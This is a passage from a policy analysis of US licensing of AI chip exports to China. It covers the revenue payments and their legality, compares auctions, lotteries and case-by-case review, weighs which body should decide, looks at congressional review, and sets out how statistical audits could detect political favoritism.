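On the same assumption, the government collected about $600 million that quarter. Every refusal costs it money immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may come years later and never become public. But the amount is tiny next to a federal budget of about $7 trillion, and an individual reviewer gets none of it. Any pressure to approve would more likely come from above, since Trump had presented the payments as a gain for the country. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes him as saying he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something" for the H20 licenses.

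BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, so the payments did not outweigh every other consideration. Nobody knows how many it would have approved without them.

The charge also ignores risk, since the seller pays the same whether the buyer's security is weak or strong. If the charge rose with risk, the government would earn the most from approving the most dangerous sales. Money also cannot undo the harm if the chips reach a foreign army. A charge can reduce the rent, but it's a poor substitute for deciding who should get the chips.

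### Legal objections to the payments

ECRA bans any fee charged "in connection with" a license application. Several former officials pointed to this ban after the 15 percent deal became public in August 2025. One of them, Thea Kendler, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025).

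The government collects the 25 percent charge differently, as a tariff on chips entering the United States. H200s are made in Taiwan, but those bound for China enter the United States because the January rule requires a US laboratory to test them. The easier review does not apply to chips sent to China directly from abroad. Dong argues that the government has only moved collection of the fee from BIS to customs.

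The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the ban's phrase "in connection with" is arguably broad enough to cover a fee charged under another law. It also notes that defenders can answer that the tariff might fall on some chips for domestic use too, and that an exporter could avoid it by making chips in the United States. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

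It is also unclear whether the tariff is a proper use of Section 232, the law behind the steel tariffs, which allows a president only to "adjust" imports. The Supreme Court accepted import license fees under that law in 1976. Trump justified this tariff by citing the threat of American dependence on foreign chips, but it does little to reduce that dependence because it exempts nearly all domestic uses. Defenders say it encourages companies to make export chips in the United States.

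The most serious objection to charging a price is constitutional. The Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has also applied it to taxes on the paperwork and insurance for export shipments. The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but courts are skeptical when the charge depends on the value of the goods. The clause may not cover the 15 percent payment on H20s, which went straight from Taiwan to China. Routing the H200 through the United States made an import tariff possible, but it also made the chips look much more like American exports.

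A lawsuit could settle these questions, but the companies that pay have little reason to bring one, because the government might respond by denying their licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for company records. Dong thinks many others could sue, including competing chipmakers, American customers who face higher prices, and states that collect less tax from Nvidia. Competitors and customers would have to convince a court that the government would have refused the licenses without the payments, and Trump's own remarks are the best evidence for that.

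Congress could repeal ECRA's fee ban, but it cannot override the Export Clause. Auctioning export licenses would raise the same problem, at least for goods shipped from the United States.

### Auctions and lotteries

Economists have long proposed auctioning import quotas, which don't raise the export problem. A quota limits how much of a product can enter a country, which pushes up its price there, and whoever holds the import licenses earns the difference between the domestic and world prices. Governments often give the licenses free to firms that imported the product in the past. In an auction, firms bid up to the difference in price, so most of that gain goes to the treasury. Officials also learn from the bids what a license is worth, which they would otherwise have to estimate from applicants' own claims. Australia and New Zealand auctioned some import quotas in the 1980s. US law has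 allowed the President to auction import licenses since 1979, but the government has generally kept giving them away.

An auction may raise much less money if one company dominates supply. In a 1990 article on auctioned quotas, Kala Krishna showed that a monopolist can raise its price until the licenses are worth almost nothing. If BIS auctioned licenses to Chinese chip buyers, Nvidia could charge more for each chip and collect most of the rent BIS meant to capture. BIS could make the chipmakers bid instead, but the strongest one would need to pay only slightly more than its closest rival could afford.

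A lottery keeps officials from awarding licenses as favors, provided that they can't influence who enters. The US Agriculture Department uses one to allocate some licenses to import dairy products. But because entering costs little, a lottery can attract people who don't intend to use the license. When the Federal Communications Commission gave out cellular telephone licenses by lottery in the 1980s, it received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators who planned to sell the license to a real telephone company. Congress authorized the commission to auction licenses in 1993. With chips, resale would be unfair too, and it could also let a buyer pass them to someone whom officials had never examined.

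### Five applicants for 100,000 chips

Suppose BIS will license 100,000 chips for a restricted country, which is about the most that a single large Chinese buyer of H200s could get (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Five foreign companies apply, and each wants all of the chips. Four are ordinary cloud companies that would each gain $10,000 per chip, or $1 billion in all. Any chip they receive has a 5 percent chance of reaching a forbidden user. The fifth company secretly buys for a military laboratory. It would gain $14,000 per chip, or $1.4 billion in all, and the chance of diversion is 50 percent. These invented figures show how the four methods differ.

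Under a fixed rule, BIS might give an equal share to every applicant that meets its published conditions. If the fifth company meets them on paper, each company gets 20,000 chips. The expected number of diverted chips is 1,000 from each ordinary company and 10,000 from the fifth, or 14,000 in all. The companies keep the full rent of $1.08 billion, and none can increase its share by lobbying the officials who apply the rule.

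Firms can still lobby the officials who write a fixed rule. A rule that lasts five years is worth five times as much as a one-year license, so in Tullock's model it would attract as much spending as five yearly contests. A rule reduces lobbying only if firms find it harder to influence, or if they have to share the gains with rivals, as they do here.

Suppose that under case-by-case review, officials give the whole quota to one company and respond only to spending on influence. Tullock's model predicts total spending of about $848 million. The fifth company spends the most, about $334 million, because it has the most to gain. It wins 39 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for each of the others. Expected diversion rises to about 22,700 chips. Real firms spend far less than the model predicts, so the total is better read as a measure of the pressure on officials. Careful officials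 might spot the fifth company and refuse it, which would cut expected diversion to 5,000 chips.

In an auction, the four ordinary companies stop bidding at $10,000 a chip. The fifth wins every time at slightly more than that, pays the Treasury about $1 billion, and keeps nearly $400 million of its gain. Expected diversion is 50,000 chips, the highest of the four methods.

In a lottery, each company has a 20 percent chance of winning all the chips. Expected diversion is 14,000 chips, the same as with equal shares, although in any one draw the fifth company gets either all the chips or none. The fifth company can also cheat by entering four shell companies, which would give it five of the nine tickets and raise expected diversion to 30,000 chips.

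| Method | Who gets most of the rent | Where firms apply pressure | Chips diverted if all five take part | Chips diverted if BIS excludes the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with equal shares | All five buyers | Writing the rule | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Case-by-case, swayed by spending | One buyer, after heavy spending | The official who decides | 22,700 | 5,000 |
| Auction | The Treasury | Admission to the auction | 50,000 | 5,000 |
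| Lottery | One lucky buyer | Admission to the draw | 14,000, or 30,000 with shell companies | 5,000 |

An auction of ordinary goods works well because the highest bidder can usually make the best use of them. With AI chips, the highest bidder may also be the most dangerous, because a military laboratory that cannot get chips elsewhere will pay a great deal for them, and so will a smuggler who can resell them at black-market prices. BIS would therefore have to screen applicants before taking bids.

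Companies will also lobby to pass the screening. An auction reduces this pressure because four equal bidders will bid away nearly all of their gains, which makes admission worth almost nothing to an honest company. Admission is still worth about $400 million to the fifth company, so an official screening bidders should be suspicious of any company that lobbies hard to get in. In a lottery among the four ordinary companies, a place in the draw is worth $250 million to each, so all of them have good reason to lobby for admission and to try to keep the others out.

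Case-by-case review still has an advantage, because pass/fail screening discards much of what screeners know about applicants. Suppose the four ordinary companies have diversion risks of 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent. A lottery or an auction among them would lead to 5,000 diverted chips on average, while an official who picked the safest company would cut that to 2,000. But to tell 2 percent from 8 percent, the official would need better evidence than the uniform "low" ratings in Nvidia's and AMD's applications.

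## Who decides, and on what record

Even a careful official needs good evidence about the buyer to choose better than a lottery would, and outsiders have reason to trust the decision only if the official leaves a record. Whoever designs the process has to settle the criteria, who decides, and the rules on overruling staff, outside contacts, recusal, hearings, written reasons and appeals, and political favoritism can affect any of these.

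### Criteria an outsider could apply

A designer can test exemption criteria before any firm applies under them. Two reviewers separately decide the same 100 old files, with the firms' names removed. If they agree on 95, the criteria leave little discretion. Disagreement on the other five will often come from a phrase, such as "appropriate safeguards", that needs a definition.

Some criteria in recent chip rules would do well in such a test. Anyone with Nvidia's sales figures can check the January rule's limit on its shipments to China. At least one criterion in the November 16, 2026 rule on remote access to chips would do badly. That rule requires a license to supply data centers that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to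 choose what each user sees. The same chips can train a language model overnight, so a claim to the exemption depends on usage records that only the data center's operator holds. An independent auditor with access to those records could check the claim.

Precise criteria also make officials refuse some good cases that nobody foresaw. The rules can let reviewers depart from a criterion if they name it and explain why. If a growing share of approvals rests on such departures, reviewers are no longer deciding cases by the criteria.

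### The deciding body

A single official can act quickly and is clearly accountable, but a firm then has only one person to persuade. The November rule gives the Commerce Secretary this kind of power over whole countries. It names five that need licenses for advanced chips, and the Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary chooses which one to consult, and neither can block the decision. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, describes the Secretary as also having wide discretion over buyers.

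An interagency vote forces a firm to persuade several departments. If a firm has a one-in-five chance of winning an undeserved vote from each of four departments, and they judge independently, its chance of winning at least three votes is about one in 37. But the same president appoints all four department heads, so a firm with allies in the White House may have much better odds. The current licensing system is a weaker safeguard than a vote, because the chair of the Operating Committee decides alone unless a department appeals.

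An independent commission offers more distance from the White House. The US International Trade Commission has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and its members serve nine-year terms. Firms seeking a tariff suspension once had to find a member of Congress to sponsor a bill. That system stalled after House rules began treating such narrow tariff cuts as earmarks, meaning spending directed to a favored recipient, and in 2016 Congress replaced it with a petition process in which the commission plays a central part.

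A firm files its petition directly with the commission during a 60-day window. The commission posts all the petitions and takes public comments for 45 days. The Commerce Department reports whether a US producer makes the product and objects to the suspension, and customs officers check whether they could recognize the product at the border. The commission then sends Congress a preliminary report and a final one, listing the petitions it recommends, sometimes with changes, and those it does not. A suspension should cost the Treasury no more than $500,000 a year, and any importer must be able to use it. The congressional committees may drop a product from the recommended list but may not add one that the commission rejected.

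That last feature, which lets politicians refuse an exemption but not grant one as a favor, is the most worth copying. A licensing system could work the same way, with political appointees free to deny a license that reviewers favored but not to approve one that reviewers opposed, at least without a special procedure.

The commission's first round of recommendations led to a 2018 law that suspended tariffs on more than 1,600 products, and the House passed its version 402 to 0. But nearly two years passed between the first petitions and the law, and a chip would be close to outdated by then. The suspensions expired at the end of 2020, and Congress did not renew them in time, although the commission had finished a second round. A chip licensing commission would have to decide cases itself instead of advising Congress, and its members and staff would need access to intelligence.

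| Deciding body | What speaks for it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| One official | Speed, and a clear person to blame | Approvals cluster after the official's private meetings |
| Interagency vote | A firm must persuade several departments | Departments stop dissenting, or dissent and never appeal |
| Independent commission | Long terms and members from both parties | Votes split by party, or seats stay empty |
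| Congress | Members answer to voters and can publish what they learn | Single members hold up cases without explanation |

### Overruling staff in writing

Whichever body decides, the staff who review the files will have superiors. If nobody can overrule the staff, their mistakes stand. If a superior can overrule them by telephone, the file will show that the decision changed but not why. Letting superiors overrule staff only by a written order that gives the reason avoids both problems.

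The trade commission can ban imports that infringe US patents, and the President then has 60 days to disapprove the ban on policy grounds. In August 2013 President Obama's trade representative, Michael Froman, set aside a ban on some older Apple devices that Samsung had won. Two months later he let stand a ban on Samsung devices that Apple had won. Froman had explained in a public letter about the first case that Samsung's patent covered an industry standard and that Samsung had promised to license it on fair terms. Apple's patents did not cover a standard. The two decisions together looked like favoritism toward the American company, but because Froman had published his reason, critics could dispute it and check whether officials applied it to the next case.

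The British civil service has a similar procedure for spending. A department's senior official who believes that a minister's plan is improper or poor value asks for a written direction. The minister can go ahead only by signing the direction, which then goes to the national auditor. The procedure can be fast. A minister signed a direction for a pandemic loan scheme that opened a week after the government announced it.

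It is unusually hard to tell who wrote the November 16 rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it and the Commerce Department administers it, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That fits reports that Commerce's leaders had resisted curbs the President wanted. If the reports are right, other officials overrode Commerce to carry out a presidential decision, which any sensible system should permit.

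BIS did not name the drafters or the companies they heard from. If an American cloud company had lobbied the Treasury for the rule's exemption for US-headquartered firms, a contact log kept at Commerce would not have included it. The duty to keep records therefore has to apply to whoever writes the decision, whichever agency they work for.

The rule also creates an opportunity for favoritism in the order in which officials review applications. Data centers that already sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", which BIS did not specify. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these existing arrangements contestable. Public comments close on January 19, which leaves BIS 29 days to change anything before the deadline. Licensing often takes longer than 90 days,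 so many operators could reach the deadline without an answer. An official could therefore do one operator a valuable favor by reviewing its application first, while still applying the same criteria to everyone. BIS could prevent this by extending the deadline for everyone who applied on time.

### Contacts, recusal and later jobs

Given the undocumented meetings in the steel program, a log should include the names, the date, the case, and a summary of what each side said. The Federal Communications Commission puts much of this work on the outside party. A company that argues its case to officials in private generally has to file a summary within two business days, and its opponents can read it.

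In chip licensing, companies also lobby the White House directly. No agency log covers a president's phone calls, and the public generally cannot request White House records until five years after a presidency ends. To fill this gap, BIS could require every applicant to list all contacts about the sale with anyone in the executive branch, including the president. A false statement already voids a license, so companies would have a strong reason to keep their own notes of these contacts. The main sign that the requirement was failing would be an applicant that listed far fewer contacts than expected from its lobbyists' bills.

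Recusal rules cover personal interests better than political ones. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial stake, and ethics rules generally keep them off cases involving an employer they left within the past year. Neither rule covers a gift to a cause the official's superior cares about. Nvidia's pledge to the White House ballroom gave no BIS reviewer a personal stake, so none had to step aside. Applicants could disclose such gifts, but they should do so to the inspector general, because a reviewer who saw the disclosure would learn which firms the President had reason to like.

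The evidence on officials' later jobs comes mainly from Congress. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) followed former congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a lobbyist's former senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent, or roughly $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasted for years, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Since a senator's departure does not reduce a lobbyist's knowledge of policy, clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

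The study measured what clients paid, and clients may have overpaid. It does not show that senators changed their votes, and a licensing office differs from the Senate. Still, it suggests a flaw in lobbying bans that last a fixed time. Senior federal officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving, and they may never represent anyone on a specific case they handled personally. But a connection keeps its value as long as the former colleague stays in office, which may be much longer than a year. A better ban would last until the appointees under whom the person served had also left.

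Such a ban would deter some of the chip engineers BIS needs, because most of them will want to work in the industry again. Barring former staff only from contacting their old office, rather than from all work for chip companies, would keep most of the benefit and deter fewer recruits.

### Hearing opponents without giving them a veto

Officials should weigh an objection by its evidence, which they often failed to do in the steel program. An objector that says it can supply a product should state its capacity and delivery time, and officials should reject the claim if it does not. Where the figures are confidential, officials can follow the practice in US antidumping cases, in which the other side's lawyers read them under a protective order and face penalties for disclosing them.

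With chips, the obvious rival may not want to object. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften limits on sales to China. American customers who cannot get chips could object under the January rule's supply condition. Nobody in the market has much reason to raise security concerns, so the government may have to appoint someone to do so. The secret court that approves intelligence surveillance can call on outside lawyers with security clearances, and a licensing body could ask similar lawyers to argue against large sales.

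Some evidence suggests that people outside the industry bring different information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, and those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The study counted citations, so it would miss a company's own sales data, and more citations do not make an argument better. It also covered general policy, not individual cases.

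A hearing can also become a formality. Tran and colleagues point to an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in response to about two-thirds of the public comments the agencies cited. Some of those comments no doubt deserved no change. In a licensing system, the warning sign would be officials answering different objections with the same stock paragraph.

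### Written reasons and appeals

A short statement of reasons should list the deciding criteria, the evidence for each, the answer to any objection, and any department that disagreed. The official should write it before announcing the decision, because officials who write their reasons after a lawsuit starts tend to write them to win the case. For about 100 large chip applications a year, this is a modest amount of work.

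Communications Daily's *Section 232 Exclusions* explains that a steel importer can challenge the denial of a tariff exclusion at the Court of International Trade, a federal court for customs and trade disputes, which often sends the case to mediation before one of its judges. Cases that continue past mediation depend on evidence about US producers' capacity and quality. In August 2020 the court sent back Commerce's denials of exclusions requested by JSW Steel, a steelmaker that imported material for its US plants, because the department had not explained them well enough for a court to review. The judge did not need to decide whether JSW deserved the exclusions.

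JSW, NLMK and Borusan Mannesmann, all US companies that rely on imported material, later settled with the government. Leibowitz, in *Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs*, counted this as the third such settlement. For these firms, settling was presumably better than waiting for another decision. But a settlement is itself a negotiated exemption, and it goes only to firms that can afford to sue, while other importers with the same facts keep paying the tariff. If the government settles, it should publish the terms and offer them to everyone in the same position.

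Exporters cannot challenge exemption decisions in court, but Congress could let judges review only whether officials followed their procedure and gave reasons, with secret evidence heard in a closed session. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, so this review would rarely change an outcome and would mainly give officials a reason to keep proper records.

An appeal open only to refused applicants is also biased, because it can correct only wrong refusals. Suppose officials wrongly approve ten applications and wrongly refuse ten. If the refused firms appeal and half win, five errors disappear, but all ten wrong approvals remain. Someone therefore needs the power to contest approvals. The inspector general, or the cleared lawyer who argued against the sale, could ask a second panel to review an approval before the goods ship.

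### Congress and chip sales

In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast proposed giving Congress a say over chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* presents the bill as an extension of the review that Congress has applied to foreign arms sales since 1976. Commerce would send each proposed license for advanced chips to Congress, which could block it within 30 days by passing a joint resolution, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, Lawfare reports, although the White House's AI adviser had criticized it.

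In addition to review, the House bill would have banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). 3DTested's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that the bill would end existing licenses and let trusted US companies run restricted chips abroad without certain licenses, provided they kept ownership and control. The trusted-company provision would create a new exemption, and whoever decides which companies qualify would need the same criteria and records as a licensing officer.

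The history of arms sales suggests that Congress would rarely block a license. A president who wants a sale can veto a resolution blocking it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If everyone votes, a company needs only 34 senators on its side. As of 2025 Congress had never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. In 1986 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto on missiles for Saudi Arabia. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip congressional review of a group of Middle East sales.

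Legislators have influenced arms sales mainly in private, before any vote. By custom, the State Department shows large sales to the chairs and senior minority members of the two foreign affairs committees, and it has usually waited while any of the four objected. A single legislator therefore has something close to a veto, without a vote or a published reason. Legislators also have donors and local employers to please. If Congress copies the arms-sale system for chips, it should make these holds public and limit how long they last.

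Congressional review would still be useful because legislators would learn about sales before BIS approved them. The House committee published its figures on Chinese buyers months after BIS had approved the sales. With 30 days' notice, members could have asked about a suspected front company before the license was issued.

Senator Jim Banks got his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Opponents fought to remove the chip provisions. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that a defense bill without them would protect US technology and avoid harming the chip industry. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the stricter chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures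 for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his endorsement was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three chip bills to the defense package, and that the package would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package by December 4.

A ban written into law leaves officials no discretion over those chips, so while it lasts no company can win a license through political favor. But if the President signs the bill around the new year and the 18 months start then, the ban could end in the middle of 2028, during a presidential campaign, when candidates most want money and companies would most want a new policy. A ban that ended in the year after an election would avoid this. For the H200, which officials can still approve case by case, the risk of favoritism depends more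 on whether the final law keeps the 30-day review.

### The case for political control

Voters elect a president partly to decide how to deal with China. If the President concludes that selling older chips serves the country, reviewers who quietly refuse every license are replacing his policy with their own. An under secretary who overrules them is then defending democratic control, no matter how much the chipmaker gains.

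This argument supports leaders' right to set policy, but not to do so in secret. A president can change the criteria for every applicant, or sign an order that overrides the reviewers in one case. Either way, voters can see the choice and judge it. Policy is harder to distinguish from favoritism when only two companies make the chips, since any policy on the H200 is a policy about Nvidia. A written reason matters more in that situation because there are hardly any similar firms to compare.

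Requiring a signature also has a legal advantage over insulating officials from the President. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of the consumer finance agency from being fired at will, and in 2025 it let President Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they sued over their dismissal. A licensing commission might therefore be less independent than its statute provided. An override rule takes no power away from the President and would still work if he could fire the commissioners at will.

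Officials insulated from politics can also make biased decisions. Security reviewers are blamed when a chip reaches a foreign army, but not when they refuse a harmless sale. Trade officials feel the opposite pressure. An outlook that favored US producers may explain much of what went wrong in the steel program, and independence would not have corrected it. It helps to put people with different outlooks on the same body and to make them answer an opponent's evidence in writing. Political appointees can also help by noticing when a whole office has stopped approving anything.

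Publishing the reason for a decision could reveal how the United States learned that a buyer was working for a foreign army. But officials can still record the reason in a classified file, which cleared lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees can read. Secrecy cannot explain the missing records in the steel program, which had few secrets of this kind.

The argument for acting quickly is much stronger for imposing a restriction than for lifting one. If officials learn that a shipment of chips is about to reach a weapons laboratory, they may have hours to stop it. They can act first and give reasons later, and the order can expire after, say, 30 days if they don't. An exporter that waits another month to sell H200s loses some money, but the delay rarely harms national security. In exceptional cases, such as when an ally at war needs equipment at once, an official can grant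 an urgent license for a small quantity while the full review continues. An official who calls ordinary commercial sales urgent should have to explain why.

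## Publishing decisions and testing them for favoritism

Written reasons and contact logs do little good if nobody outside the licensing office reads them. An auditor looking for favoritism can compare the outcomes of many similar requests, or trace a few cases through the office to see where their handling changed. Comparing outcomes requires records of refusals as well as approvals, and governments differ greatly in how much they publish.

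### What outsiders can see

The requests, comments and decisions on US tariff exclusions were online with the firms' names, so researchers could match them with political donations without help from the agencies.

US export licenses are secret by law, and even legislators who have read one cannot describe it. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks warned that the first license for Nvidia's H200 sales to China put national security at risk, but disclosure restrictions kept them from giving details (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026)). On May 5 Senator Chris Coons asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say within a week how many H200s BIS had licensed and how many had shipped (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026)). BIS had tables of the approved sales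 by May 11, but the public did not see them until a House committee released them on November 19.

The tables did not include the shipment information Coons had asked for, and the public still has only partial information. For example, AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

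The United Kingdom publishes licensing figures every quarter. The Export Control Joint Unit, which decides on British licenses, published its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) for January to March 2026 in late August. The unit made 2,705 decisions on standard licenses, which let one exporter send specified goods to a specified recipient. It issued 2,594, refused 110 and revoked one. The tables go back to 2008 and group licenses by destination, type of goods and value. Britain also publishes information on appeals and how often officials cited each ground for refusal, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls licensing data*.

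Outsiders can use these figures to check whether officials' decisions match announced policy. The unit refused an average of 304 standard licenses a year from 2008 to 2024, but at least 500 in each year from 2023 to 2025. It attributes the increase mainly to tighter controls on military uses, which it applied to China in 2022. *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that most of the 600 refusals in 2024 were for exports to China, which fits that explanation. An increase that no announced policy explained would be a reason to ask questions.

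The British figures cannot reveal favoritism toward a particular firm, because they do not name exporters. They also leave out some case outcomes. The processing figures imply that the unit closed about 3,750 standard applications in early 2026, roughly 1,000 more than it decided. In those remaining cases, the exporter withdrew, the unit stopped work, or the goods needed no license. An auditor would want to see the withdrawals, because an official can quietly tell one applicant that it will lose and show another how to fix its form.

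The stated values are unreliable too. The total fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, and the unit warns that some exporters request much more than they expect to ship to avoid exceeding their licenses. Each release also revises earlier tables, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls*, so an auditor who wants to know what officials first reported needs to keep old copies.

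Publication can also lapse for practical reasons. Britain published licensing decisions in an online database, but when it introduced a new licensing system, officials had to add the new cases partly by hand. They stopped doing so from 2023 because the work was becoming unsustainable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Reports and Statistics Home*. A law that requires publication should therefore also require licensing software that can produce the data.

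| Program | Applicant named? | Each decision public? | Information on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel and aluminum exclusions | Yes | Yes | Objections and a short explanation |
| US exclusions for Chinese goods | Yes | Yes | Comments and a short explanation |
| US export licenses | No, apart from one release by Congress | No, with the same exception | Yearly totals |
| UK export licenses | No | No, grouped by destination and goods | Quarterly counts, grounds and appeals |

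### What officials could release

Approvals are easier to publish than refusals. Once the goods have shipped, BIS could publish the seller's name, product, country, quantity and dates while keeping prices secret. Rivals would learn something about the seller's customers, but delaying publication by six months or a year would make the information less useful to them.

The House release, which named buyers and quantities about six months after the decisions, gives a rough idea of the cost of publishing such details. On the day of the release, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 percent and AMD's 7.7 percent, while the Nasdaq fell 2.2 percent, Inquisitr reports. It is hard to know how much of this the records caused, since Nvidia's shares had already been falling for days during a scandal over its chief executive. Investors may also have a fair claim to know how much a company's sales depend on a contested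 license.

Naming a refused buyer could do more harm, because it would tell a front company that American officials had noticed it, and its owners could set up another. But an auditor needs to see the refusals. BIS could give each company a permanent code, so that outsiders could see, for example, that company 17 was refused three times on facts much like those on which company 22 was approved. Codes would hide most exporters, but not one that applied to ship hundreds of thousands of H200s. Grouping cases would also work poorly, because statistical offices usually withhold groups of only a few cases, and most groups of chip licenses would be that small.

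For chips, it would be better to let auditors examine the records on site. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers use confidential business data in secure facilities and reviews their results before release. BIS could do the same with license files. This would take money and staff time, and giving more people access would raise the risk of a leak, but a second team could check any finding against the same files.

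### A statistical audit, step by step

Research on exclusions for Chinese goods is a good starting point. The unit of analysis is one firm's request for one product. The auditor should also record the firm's parent company, because a parent's political connections can help all its subsidiaries.

The outcome is usually approval or refusal. For licenses, the auditor should also record how much of the requested quantity officials approved, because they can favor a firm by cutting its request less than other firms' requests. Withdrawn requests need their own category.

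Next, someone who knows neither the firm's name nor the result scores each request against the stated criteria. Applicants' own answers may not be good enough. When USTR asked applicants whether their product fell under China's "Made in China 2025" plan, virtually none said yes and many gave no answer, so Fotak and colleagues had to use a newspaper's list of products instead. An auditor with the case files could also score the severity of economic harm, which the public data barely measure.

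The auditor then measures each firm's political support from before anyone knew the program would exist, as Fotak and colleagues did with donations from the 2016 election cycle. They also counted personal donations by each firm's top five executives and checked that the tariffs had surprised investors, who pushed down the shares of affected firms. An audit of the steel program should do all this for objectors too.

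This timing rule leaves out gifts made while the program is running, such as Nvidia's pledge to the White House ballroom. Those are the gifts most likely to be part of a bargain. The auditor can report them separately, but a correlation between these gifts and exemptions would not by itself show favoritism, because a firm with a lot at stake may both give more and prepare a better application.

The last step is to compare similar requests. A regression can estimate how much political support changes the chance of approval when the criteria scores are equal. A simpler test uses pairs of requests for the same product that officials decided differently. Suppose an auditor finds 200 such pairs, each with one donor to the governing party and one non-donor. If politics is irrelevant, donors should win about 100 of them. A split at least as uneven as 120 to 80, in either direction, would arise by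 chance less than one time in 100. If donors won 120, the auditor would still have to check that the products were the same and that the donors had not filed better evidence.

The auditor can also compare decisions before and after a change of government. If a program continues under the other party, an advantage that comes from political favor should move to that party's supporters, while one that comes from better lawyers should stay with the same companies. The auditor should write down the analysis plan before seeing any outcomes, since testing 20 measures of political support can be expected to make about one look significant at the 5% level by luck.

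### How many requests an audit needs

An audit with too few requests will find nothing even if officials are playing favorites. Auditors commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. If officials approve a share p of ordinary requests and a share q of supporters' requests, the number needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

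The factor of 7.85 comes from the two error rates. USTR approved 14.6 percent of the requests in Fotak and colleagues' sample, and Republican donors' apparent advantage was about 4 percentage points. To detect a rise from 14.6 to 18.6 percent, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.125 + 0.151) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,350 requests in each group.

That formula is for independent requests, but requests from the same firm tend to succeed or fail together. The firms in that sample filed an average of 19.44 requests each. If differences between firms account for a tenth of the variation in outcomes (an invented but moderate figure), the auditor needs 2.84 times as many requests (1 + 18.44 × 0.1).

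| Supporters' approval rate, compared with 14.6% for others | Requests per group if independent | Requests per group with 19.44 per firm | Firms per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 5,160 | 14,700 | 755 |
| 18.6% | 1,350 | 3,850 | 198 |
| 24.6% | 240 | 690 | 36 |

Detecting a four-point gap would therefore take nearly 200 firms in each group. The sample had about 360 firms, and only about a third had a political action committee, so even one of the largest exemption programs on record was barely big enough for this test. An audit of a smaller program could probably detect only blatant favoritism, and officials should not present a finding of "no significant effect" as proof that there was none.

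### Why the method fails for AI chips

BIS approved 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), a story that an Ohio news site credits to an "Automated Staff Reporter." The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release gives the number of chips but not the number of applications. The count is still plausible, because EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists nine approvals from the tables, covering 572,000 chips, which would leave about 308,000 for the other twelve.

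If the two companies had each filed 20 applications, the audit could reliably detect only a very large gap in approval rates, such as 50 percent for one and 88 percent for the other.

More applications would not solve the problem, because with only two sellers no number of licenses can separate the effect of Nvidia's politics from that of its chips, customers and legal staff. The company with stronger political ties would do better half the time by chance alone. Even six sellers would barely be enough, because if three were donors, all three would do better than the other three by chance one time in 20.

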